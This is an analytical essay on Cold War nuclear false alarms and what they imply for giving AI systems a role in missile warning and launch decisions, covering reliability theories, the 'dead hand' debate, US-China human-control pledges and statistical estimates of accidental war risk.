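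If any one radar can raise the alarm, extra radars serve as backups against missing an attack, but they also make false alarms more common. Requiring several radars to agree makes false alarms rarer but increases the chance of missing an attack. High-reliability theory recommends backups, but that advice does not settle which rule a warning system should use.

The Thomasville radar was still being modified when the other two gave their false warnings. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a declassified history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, dates the start of Thomasville's missile watch to 30 October. Sagan found that the radar was out of action for more than 16 percent of the emergency, and that for the first few days classified messages from headquarters took over two hours to reach it. A man who says he was one of its operators commented under Kelly's article that it also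 gave a false warning, which the crew soon recognized as false. The declassified history mentions no false warnings in its pages on Falling Leaves, but this is weak evidence, because those pages cover only Thomasville and the historians wrote too soon to assess what had happened.

*High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, covers Sagan's comparison of the two theories. Each side can find some support in the events of October 1962.

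| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leaders can put it first | It competes with other goals | Speed came first, and sites lacked spare parts and trained crews |
| Backups | They make up for failures | They add new ways to fail | Laredo raised a false alarm |
| Training | It prepares people for surprises | Nobody can practice for what nobody has imagined | A test tape helped cause an alarm |
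| Learning | Organizations correct their mistakes | Blame and secrecy distort the record | The Air Force fixed one problem at once, but its reports left out the alarms |

Overall, Sagan thought the evidence favored Perrow. A defender of high-reliability theory could fairly object that a system put together in days is very different from an aircraft carrier with decades of practice. But forces are most likely to improvise in a severe crisis, which is also when a false warning would be most dangerous.

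The missing reports seem to me the more serious finding, because an organization cannot learn from an alarm that is absent from its own records. Soviet secrecy about Petrov's alarm had the same drawback.

### The check that caused the alarms

NORAD's line-check message of 1980 is an example of a safety device that created a new way to fail. NORAD used it to detect broken circuits, but because it looked like an attack report, a faulty chip could turn it into a false alarm.

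Perrow thought the test message's resemblance to a real warning was probably deliberate, to make sure that a message in that form could get through. If so, making the test realistic also made it dangerous. He compared NORAD's officers with the operators at Three Mile Island, who knew what the automatic system had told a valve to do but not what the valve had done. NORAD's officers likewise didn't know what messages their system had actually sent.

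High-reliability theorists can point out that the backups worked, because officers checked the warning against sensor data. NORAD also learned from the mistake and changed the message, although its first fix did not stop the fault from recurring.

The episode doesn't show that such failures are inevitable. Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failures that engineers could have predicted, and a standard error check would have caught most of the wrong digits. Dulac and colleagues think his theory is too pessimistic here. They say the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity, but engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the system instead. NORAD removed the hazard by changing the message, which added nothing to the system. It also added complexity with a new display, which gave three shifts of staff another screen to watch.

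### What would prove either theory wrong?

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's book. In "A Strawman Speaks Up," La Porte objected that his group had described how some unusual organizations behaved and had never promised that good management could rule out accidents. He did not accept that the two bodies of work were rivals. Perrow welcomed the book as an improvement on his own theory because it paid more attention to power and group interests within organizations. Sagan responded by calling for a political theory of reliability that would cover who gains from safety and who gains from hiding mistakes.

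If La Porte was right, Sagan tested a stronger claim than the Berkeley group made. But the group's weaker claim is only that some organizations have done well so far, which gives little reason to rely on nuclear safeguards.

Critics have also complained that it is unclear what evidence would refute either theory. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for 40 years without an accident, a follower of Perrow can say that such accidents are rare or that the system had more slack than it seemed. If an organization with an excellent record has a disaster, a high-reliability theorist can say that it had stopped doing what made it reliable.

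Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization meets this standard. A plant that could fail in any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could have a fatal accident every day and still count as highly reliable. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

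Near misses are especially easy to fit to both theories. A false alarm that people catch is a failure of the equipment and a success of the safeguards, so each side can count it as evidence. Sagan partly avoided this problem by testing narrower claims that the archives could have disproved, such as that backups cause false alarms and that official reports leave out mistakes.

Later writers have mostly tried to avoid choosing between the two views. Pidgeon (1997), in *The limits to safety?*, asked what kind of culture allows an organization to learn. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes the harmless outcome of past false alarms mostly to conservative engineering. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, examines how armed forces buy and develop it. That approach fits the case of NORAD, which had unsuccessfully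 requested a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm.

### Slack between the warning and the weapons

A government can decide how soon a warning leads to a launch, even though it cannot make what happens in the sky any simpler. That timing is where Perrow's theory applies most directly to machine launch authority. A computer that fires as soon as it detects an attack is about as tightly coupled as a system can be. The order of steps is fixed, no step can be delayed, and the only protections are the ones its designers thought of.

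On 28 October 1962, a computer programmed to launch on a radar warning would have launched on Moorestown's false report. NORAD waited until the predicted time of impact had passed and nothing had exploded. A computer could have waited too, if its rule required an explosion before launch. Slack, meaning time to catch an error before acting, can therefore come from a machine's rules as well as from a person, and a president who must decide within a few minutes has little of it. Perrow's theory therefore counts against launch on warning by a president as well as against machine launch.

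People can use the available time in ways nobody planned. An officer can telephone another site or ask whether somebody is running a test. Perrow thought such improvised recovery was possible mainly in loosely coupled systems, so keeping a person in the decision helps much more when there is an hour to spare than when there are two minutes.

High-reliability theory gives a different reason for caution: an organization has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. After false alarms that did no harm, engineers filtered out the moon's echoes and NORAD changed its line check. If a machine with launch authority made a mistake, there might be no chance to correct it afterward. Engineers could instead connect the computer to the sensors but not to the missiles, and record when it would have fired. I think this test would be useful, but years of calm would not show how the computer would behave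 in a crisis like that of 1962, with makeshift radars joining the network and forces on alert.

Schelling had argued that a government can safely wait only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Waiting then protects against the next false alarm without anyone having to predict its cause. Dulac and colleagues illustrate the general point with lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. Riding out an attack offers similar protection, provided that reports of explosions are more reliable than the screen that falsely showed in June 1980 that missiles had already landed.

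## How are the old alarms used in the argument about AI and nuclear weapons?

In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). They argued that the United States may need an artificial intelligence (AI) system that detects an attack, chooses a response and orders it. Critics had accused the Pentagon of planning such a system in the early 1980s. Lowther and McGiffin expected readers to think of *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames* but did not discuss any real false alarm. One of the first replies mentioned Petrov.

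Few people have defended automatic launch since then, and several governments have promised to leave the decision to humans. But armed forces are increasingly using AI to sort the data people use to decide, and the failures of 1960 to 1983 all occurred in that kind of work.

### Six minutes

Lowther and McGiffin begin their argument with flight times, which had already shrunk from hours for bombers to minutes for missiles. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Russia and China were also developing cruise missiles that are hard to detect. The first weapons to land might destroy the American command system before a president could give an order.

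Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect the attack and have the authority to pick one of the approved responses and direct the launch. A later article in War on the Rocks compares the idea to the Soviet system Perimeter, because both were meant to guarantee retaliation. But Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat," so a false alarm could set it off.

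Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to a dead hand than their title suggests. They also considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing missiles near enemies' borders to force them to negotiate. Peter Singer, a security analyst, told Motherboard that some of the article crossed into "bad science fictionland," but he didn't think the AI was its worst suggestion. Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea" and thought it was probably best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned response. They admitted that such help would save only a little time. In 2024, they renewed their call for a dead hand.

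The six-minute figure is a weaker argument for letting a computer launch on warning than it seems. At an altitude of 100,000 feet, five times the speed of sound is about 1.5 kilometers a second, so the missile would travel 540 kilometers in six minutes. It could reach Washington in that time from a ship in the Atlantic, but the Minuteman silos in Montana are roughly 900 kilometers from the Pacific, or ten minutes away. The shortest warning times therefore threaten the president more than they threaten the silos, and a government can prepare for the loss of a president in other ways, such as passing authority to a successor.

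Launching that quickly would also mean giving up dual phenomenology, the requirement that a second kind of sensor confirm an attack. Marsh estimated in 1985 that radar would need at least 5.5 minutes to confirm a launch. Her figure is for ballistic missiles and older equipment. But if a missile took six minutes to arrive and radar took about as long as she estimated, a computer that waited for radar would have almost no time left to launch. To gain much time, it would have to act on one kind of sensor.

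### A future without Petrov

Two weeks after the proposal appeared, Field (2019) recalled in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Petrov had judged the warning of five missiles to be false. Field thought it was at least uncertain whether an AI would have done the same. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told him that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that the risk was "that the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment," or "that there is no Petrov."

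Only the second of these risks comes from automatic launch. The first arises when a person still makes the decision but an AI supplies the warning. Petrov's case is relevant to both but isn't conclusive about either. Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, a president could have decided in advance not to respond to an attack by five missiles. The computer would then not have launched in September 1983, though it might also have failed to respond to a real attack that began with a few missiles.

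Horowitz also objected that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so a warning algorithm would have to be trained on simulated attacks. The objection is stronger for recognizing an attack than for recognizing a missile, since satellites have observed many real test launches. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. Field's article doesn't mention this incident, but an AI trained on similar simulations might have classified the attack as real with especially high confidence.

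In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply in War on the Rocks, O'Brien (2019) opposed the plan without using any of the old alarms. O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance. He wrote that Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile on a long flight, which gives a president more time. He added that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could not reach SAC's old headquarters in Nebraska, and that American submarines at sea could retaliate whatever happened on land.

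O'Brien also questioned Lowther and McGiffin's comparison with a program that had mastered the board game Go. The program receives the position of every stone, but in a crisis an enemy would try to feed the warning system false data and might destroy some of its sensors. He doubted that a computer would cope with this better than people, and he wanted AI to be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself."

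O'Brien's historical example was a warning that analysts missed. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, months after American leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien thought automated sorting could find such connections almost at once. He noted that the US Navy had been using as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors collected. His example supports using automated sorting, though the false alarms are a reason to be careful with it.

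Horowitz expected the United States to reject automatic launch because US forces could retaliate even after a surprise attack. This was essentially Schelling's answer to false alarms in 1960. Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that riding out an attack means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop the missiles already on their way, so it could save those people only by deterring the attack.

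### What the promises cover

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny funding for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The bill did not become law. In December 2024, Congress passed a milder provision as Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025. Under that section, American policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section also mentions checking messages from commanders, the safeguard that failed in the novel *Fail-Safe*.

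In October 2024, a national security memo from President Biden prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The next month, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had previously resisted declaring this publicly. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's center for AI, took the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

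The consensus has limits. In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Futurism reported that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists had told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have "no standing guidance" on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. A senior official answered that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. Both statements can be true, because requiring a person to order a launch does not determine what an AI may do before the order.

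President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The two sides' accounts differ considerably.

| | China's account | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A written report by the state news agency | A television interview the next day |
| On human control | Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI |
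| On military action | Nothing | No major operation should begin without a human being involved |
| On nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing specific |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control and attributes no remark about AI to Trump. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers Bessent's interview. Voice of America reported that the agreement he described appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

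Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action than the Lima agreement but may require less of the person. In the 2024 Lima agreement, the two presidents agreed that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Bessent's version, a duty officer with two minutes to veto a computer's launch would be "involved," even if the officer had only the computer's information. People were involved in every American and Soviet alarm from 1960 to 1983, so a promise to keep them involved would not by itself have required any change to those systems.

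In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a president still decides whether to launch nuclear weapons but has little basis for the choice. Warning satellites miss the launch of a single missile, radar picks it up on its way to Chicago, and nobody knows who fired it. Advisers press the president to choose a response before it lands. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo that the film understated how well American interceptors work. That objection does not settle whether a president could decide sensibly in the time available.

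### Which kind of AI do the alarms concern?

Militaries already use AI to sort data. The American military used AI more extensively in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier war, according to the South China Morning Post. One of its programs, Maven, combined data from many sources and recommended possible operations. It is harder to establish from public sources how much AI the missile-warning network itself uses. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes AI being rapidly integrated into nuclear and related systems. It says AI improves strategic warning but also creates new kinds of vulnerability and uncertainty.

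No machine had authority to launch during the old alarms, so the alarms are direct evidence about machines that sort data. They are only indirect evidence about machines that launch, though they are relevant because those machines would act on the same data. A better program for recognizing missiles would have helped with some of the alarms but not all.

| Alarm | What went wrong | Would better recognition have helped? |
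|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar equipment treated the moon's echoes as missiles | Probably, if the program had learned what a moonrise looks like |
| November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on live screens | No, because the data were designed to look like an attack |
| June 1980 | A chip altered messages after the analysis | No, unless the program also checked the messages |
| September 1983 | Software misread a satellite's signal, probably sunlight on clouds | Perhaps, but the system may never have met that alignment before |

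Officers in 1979 and 1980 could check NORAD's warning against direct sensor data. An AI that combined all the sensor data into one assessment might find connections that analysts miss, as O'Brien hoped. But if every command post received the same assessment, any mistake in it would reach them all, and officers would lose the contradictions between posts that helped in June 1980. They would need some satellite and radar data that had not passed through the AI, and enough training to read it.

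They would also need someone who could explain the AI's conclusion. Podvig doubts that a human in the loop guarantees much. He points out that calling NORAD might not have resolved the June 1980 alarm if the warning had come from an AI that NORAD's staff did not understand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) made a related point about *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which people nominally make the decisions but defer to a machine until they lose control of events.

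A promise about who gives the launch order addresses none of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article that cites the Lima agreement, suggests that the United States and China might also agree on human involvement in early-warning systems. That would come closer to addressing what failed in the old alarms. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel might let one government explain a false alarm before the other reacted to its alert.

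*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a journal article, concludes that governments are unlikely to agree on binding limits, because even highly intrusive inspections could not reliably verify compliance. For example, an inspector might see an officer approve every launch in a drill and still not know whether a software update could remove that step.

The same article proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing suitable tasks for it. Safer tasks have low stakes, leave time for people to review the results, and have clear standards for success. It should also be possible to isolate the AI if it fails. Deciding within minutes whether an attack is under way has high stakes and leaves too little time for review. Predicting when known satellites will pass over a radar would be a much more suitable task, since staff could check the forecast hours ahead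 and compare it with what the radar then detected. Moorestown's operators could have used such a forecast on 28 October 1962, when a passing satellite contributed to their false alarm.

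## What can a handful of near misses prove about machines and people?

A computer with authority to launch would have received the same warnings as NORAD's officers, so NORAD's counts show roughly how often a simple launch rule would have triggered a launch by mistake. The counts are much weaker evidence of how well the officers judged, because only a few of the warnings were hard to dismiss.

### A hundred possible threats a year

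Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or 98 a year. None of the threats was an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 each year, and the system would have detected it. Over 1,000 years, NORAD would have evaluated about 98,000 false warnings and one true one. About one in 100,000 of these warnings would be real, and a computer that launched on every one would have launched about every four days.

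Nearly all of an early-warning system's warnings can be false even when its equipment is accurate, because attacks are so much rarer than mistakes. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If we think of the system as judging every minute whether an attack is under way, 98 false warnings a year is one mistake in about 5,400 judgments, an accuracy of 99.98 percent. Even if the chance of an attack were as high as 1 in 10 each year, only about one warning in 1,000 would be real.

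Sennott and Crissey counted every evaluation of a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh objected, since nobody proposed launching at such a low level of warning. She counted only the cases that reached a threat assessment conference before anyone had confirmed the threat. Her figures from NORAD show six of these conferences from 1977 to 1983.

| Level of warning | Warnings a year | Share that would be real, with one attack in 1,000 years |
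|---|---|---|
| Possible threats, 1979 to June 1980 | 98 | 1 in 98,000 |
| Possible threats, 1983 | 255 | 1 in 255,000 |
| Threat assessment conferences, 1979 to June 1980 | 2.7 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Threat assessment conferences, 1977 to 1983 | 0.9 | 1 in 860 |

The number of possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh thought this was because NORAD had more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. If she was right, the rise doesn't mean the system was getting worse.

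Waiting for the higher level removes most of the false warnings, but a computer set to launch at that level would still have done so almost once a year. Marsh used the same figure when she wrote that launch on warning would put the president "in the 'hot' seat nearly once per year," though a false alarm would also have to last long enough to be convincing.

The table understates a little how well machines could do, because it treats all warnings at one level alike. A designer could require a warning of several hundred missiles before the machine launches, which would exclude most of the 147 possible threats but not the simulated attack of November 1979. The table also overstates how well machines would do, because officers were partly responsible for reducing 98 warnings a year to fewer than three, and a computer would need its own way to do that.

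### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a satellite and a radar each give 100 false alarms a year, at random times, and each alarm lasts five minutes. A computer launches only if both alarms are sounding at once. Two alarms overlap if the radar's begins within five minutes before or after the satellite's, a ten-minute window.

- Chance that a given satellite alarm overlaps with one from the radar: 100 × 10 ÷ 525,600 = 0.0019
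- Overlaps a year: 100 × 0.0019 = 0.19, or one in about five years

If there were one attack in 1,000 years, about one in 190 double warnings would be real. That is about 500 times better than a single sensor, but the computer would probably still start a war within a decade. With a third independent sensor, a triple false alarm would happen once in 3,700 years.

Marsh calculated a much longer wait, 19,500 years, mainly because she assumed far fewer false alarms. The calculation multiplies the two sensors' false-alarm rates, so if both rates rise tenfold, overlaps become 100 times as common.

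Like Marsh's figure, this one holds only if the sensors fail independently. If 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms had a cause that also set off a false alarm on the radar, there would be one such double false alarm a year, five times as many as would occur by chance. Preventing the satellite's other false alarms would hardly reduce the total number of double false alarms.

A crisis could remove the protection in another way. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), published with a study of accidental war, quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence of an attack. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (reports on whether an attack was likely), and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could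 be enough. At 100 false alarms a year, a month-long crisis would contain about eight. Blair also reported that NORAD was ready to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

### Four right answers

Judged with the same care about numbers, the human record is much weaker evidence than its admirers usually notice. In the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, the officers correctly decided each time that there was no attack.

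Suppose officers misjudge a fraction *p* of such cases, independently. The chance that they get four right in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴. If they were wrong half the time, they would still have a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect record. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

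(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

Four correct judgments therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 53 percent. They are just as compatible with a failure rate of zero.

| Correct judgments without a mistake | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 6 | 39 percent |
| 147 | 2 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

The 147 possible threats and the thousands of routine conferences are a poor substitute for the near misses. Most were easy, and success with easy cases is weak evidence of how people would handle an alarm that looks like a real attack. The cases were also not independent, since much the same staff handled them with the same training and procedures.

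No machine had launch authority, so none has a record to compare with people's. A designer can at least test a proposed launch rule on every warning in the archive, which would quickly expose a rule that fires every four days. But passing would not show how the rule would handle an alarm unlike any in the archive.

Another problem with the officers' record is that nobody has ever had to recognize a real nuclear missile attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time, and so would a machine that never launched. We therefore can't use the record to estimate how often people or computers would miss a real attack.

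### The alarms missing from the record

Every false alarm that historians can study ended without a nuclear war. Suppose there were 16 copies of the Cold War, each with four serious false alarms, and that officers misjudged half of all such alarms and every misjudgment led to war. On average, one copy would get through all four alarms in peace. Its historians would find four correct judgments and no mistakes, just as they would if officers were nearly perfect. A peaceful record is still some evidence of safety, because it is more likely in a safe world, but it cannot include a misjudgment that led to nuclear war, which would be the strongest evidence against the officers.

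Secrecy keeps other cases out of the record. When Borning looked for Soviet false alarms in the 1980s, he could not establish whether there had been any. He cited a paper on accidental nuclear war by a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that discussed American failures but no Soviet ones. After the alarms of June 1980, a Pentagon official would not say whether the United States knew of similar Soviet alarms. Petrov's alarm was still secret when Borning published in 1987. On the American side, NORAD chose not to release its false-alarm rates after the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the study that the appendix accompanies.

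Wright points out that some causes of false alarms may not have occurred yet. If a coincidence of weather, orbits and software happens once in 50 years on average, there was a 63 percent chance that it would not happen between 1960 and 1983. Engineers could therefore infer almost nothing from its absence from the list of alarms.

Most of the well-documented alarms also came in relatively calm times. The exceptions, such as the false reports from makeshift radars during the Cuban missile crisis, are too few to measure how much fear affects judgment. Chatham House, a London research institute, tried to isolate the effect of the security environment by comparing Petrov's alarm, the Able Archer exercise and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The comparison can suggest how tension matters but not how much, because there are only three cases and they differ in many other ways.

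### Believing the screen, and ignoring it

Experiments can provide some of the evidence that the historical record lacks, because researchers can repeat them and include real emergencies. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and they did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the computer didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were completely reliable.

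This is close to the situation in November 1979, when NORAD's display showed an attack but the sensors detected nothing. The officers believed the better evidence, which many of the participants in the experiment failed to do. The experiment doesn't show that the officers were lucky, because they were professionals who regularly checked such discrepancies, and several command posts were checking this one at once. It does show that access to correct data doesn't guarantee that people will believe it.

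Michael Horowitz, who had worried that a future Petrov would not use his judgment, later tested over-trust on a much larger scale with Lauren Kahn. In their 2024 study, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The finding supports training, but a brief introduction to a system might be worse than none. The participants were also members of the public taking a survey, who did not face the pressure of a missile warning.

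People can make the opposite mistake and ignore a real warning when a system raises too many false alarms. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 warnings of possible collisions that an air traffic system in West Africa issued over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored every warning would have been right more than 99 percent of the time but would have missed the two real ones.

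In July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores uranium for weapons. They set off an alarm, but the guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Harold Brown had worried in 1980 that false alarms might lead missile-warning officers to ignore a real one too.

The evidence from outside the nuclear record points to two opposing human weaknesses rather than one that a designer could correct. People may believe a generally reliable computer too readily, or stop listening after hundreds of false alarms. Missile-warning officers faced both pressures, because their computers rarely falsely reported an attack but their sensors flagged a possible threat every few days.

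### Putting a yearly figure on the danger

Several researchers have combined the false-alarm counts with assumptions about crises and leaders to estimate the chance of an accidental war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the steps from a warning to a launch. They concluded that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless governments adopted launch on warning. Both superpowers, they found, seemed to expect to adopt it. Using NORAD's data, they calculated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

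The 50 percent figure applies only during a long crisis, and only if both sides have adopted launch on warning. Even then, a leader might refuse to launch, so the chance of war is lower than 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on how much time officers have. Barrett and colleagues borrowed some of these assumptions, including that officers need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm. In their formula, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). Wallace and colleagues' best guess was that American leaders using launch on warning would have about 20 minutes to decide if the missiles seemed to come from Soviet soil, and a little over three minutes if they seemed to come from submarines. The formula gives a 0.3 percent chance that an alarm is still unresolved after 20 minutes, and a 40 percent chance after 3.25. With eight alarms in a month-long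 crisis, the chance that at least one is still unresolved at the deadline is about 2 percent if all of them point to land-based missiles, and 98 percent if all point to submarines.

Barrett and colleagues went further and estimated the yearly chance that either the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. Their model works like this:

1. False alarms arrive at random, at the rates NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983. The model assumes that the Russian system behaves like the American one.
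2. Each year has a chance of between 0 and 6 percent of a crisis as severe as the Cuban one, most likely 2 percent. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
3. Some false alarms reach the leaders, especially in a crisis, when one type of sensor is enough.
4. The leaders then launch with a certain probability.
5. A computer runs the sum 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a range.

A nuclear explosion set off by terrorists could also be mistaken for an attack, but in the model this adds little to the risk.

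| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | If leaders might launch in calm times | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Median | 0.9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 90 percent range | 0.02 to 7 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

About half the risk in the middle column comes from crises, although the assumed figures imply that the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. This supports Borning's view that a safe record in calm times is a poor guide to the danger.

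The fourth step is the weakest. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one, Boris Yeltsin in 1995, who had considered it. They began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for Yeltsin's decision not to launch. This gives an average chance of one in three that a leader who receives a serious false alarm in calm times will launch. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average for a crisis stayed at one in two.

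Those figures reflect ignorance more than any knowledge of leaders. Assuming that a leader in calm times would refuse 99 times out of 100 would cut that part of the risk by a factor of about 33. Elsewhere in the model, the same method raises the estimated danger of each false alarm when there have been fewer of them, because there is less evidence that officers handle them well. Halving the number of alarms therefore doesn't halve the estimated risk.

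Barrett and colleagues checked their answer against history, using the same calculation that gives 53 percent for four alarms. No mistaken launch occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but that rules out only a yearly risk above 8 percent. The researchers admitted that many readers would find that limit too high to be a useful test, and advised them to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

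The comparisons between policies are probably more useful. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. A critic could reject the 0.9 percent figure and still accept that extra time prevents mistakes. The estimate of how much it helps still depends on the model. Each government would also need a way to verify where the other's submarines were.

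Other estimates look similar. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered accidents, crises and conventional wars that turn nuclear, and put the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent, or slightly more than 1 percent a year. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also worked with a figure of about 1 percent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's work and all three estimates rest on the same short history.

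### Luck or restraint?

If the chance of a nuclear war was more than half, the world was lucky to avoid one. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) take this view in *Too Close for Comfort*, which lists 13 cases of "near nuclear use" between 1962 and 2002, including the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983. They argue that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying procedures, and that nobody should count on the next person to do the same.

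Benoît Pelopidas, one of the report's co-authors, has since argued that success makes governments overconfident. His paper *The unbearable lightness of luck* examines why they fail to learn how little control they had over past crises, with France as a particularly clear example. The danger is that governments take each crisis that ends well as proof of good management.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reached the opposite conclusion after reviewing 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that even the worst incidents were not very close to war. On this view, war was avoided because people were cautious, and they would probably be cautious again. This fits the broader theory, which d'Ambruoso (2021) defends in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, that nuclear weapons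 have changed how the states that own them behave.

Counting cases cannot settle this. Even if Tertrais is right that people handled all 49 incidents well, the record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent per incident. At about 0.7 incidents a year, the yearly risk could be anywhere from practically zero to 4 percent, and the upper figure is twice Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate.

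Tertrais has a better argument in the details of each case, which show how many more things would have had to go wrong before nuclear weapons were used. The list in *Too Close for Comfort* is too inclusive. "Near nuclear use" is a poor description of what happened in June 1980, when no conference reached the president. The list also attributes the November 1979 alarm to an exercise tape, a simpler explanation that the declassified documents don't support.

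But the number of remaining safeguards depends on circumstances that nobody chose. In June 1980, the officers' screens contradicted each other because a chip failed at random, and there was no nuclear crisis that month. The officers were careful, but they were also lucky in the kind of alarm they got. Either luck or restraint could explain the outcome, which may be why the dispute has lasted. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, an essay critical of nuclear alarmism, concedes that nobody knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and points out that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War.

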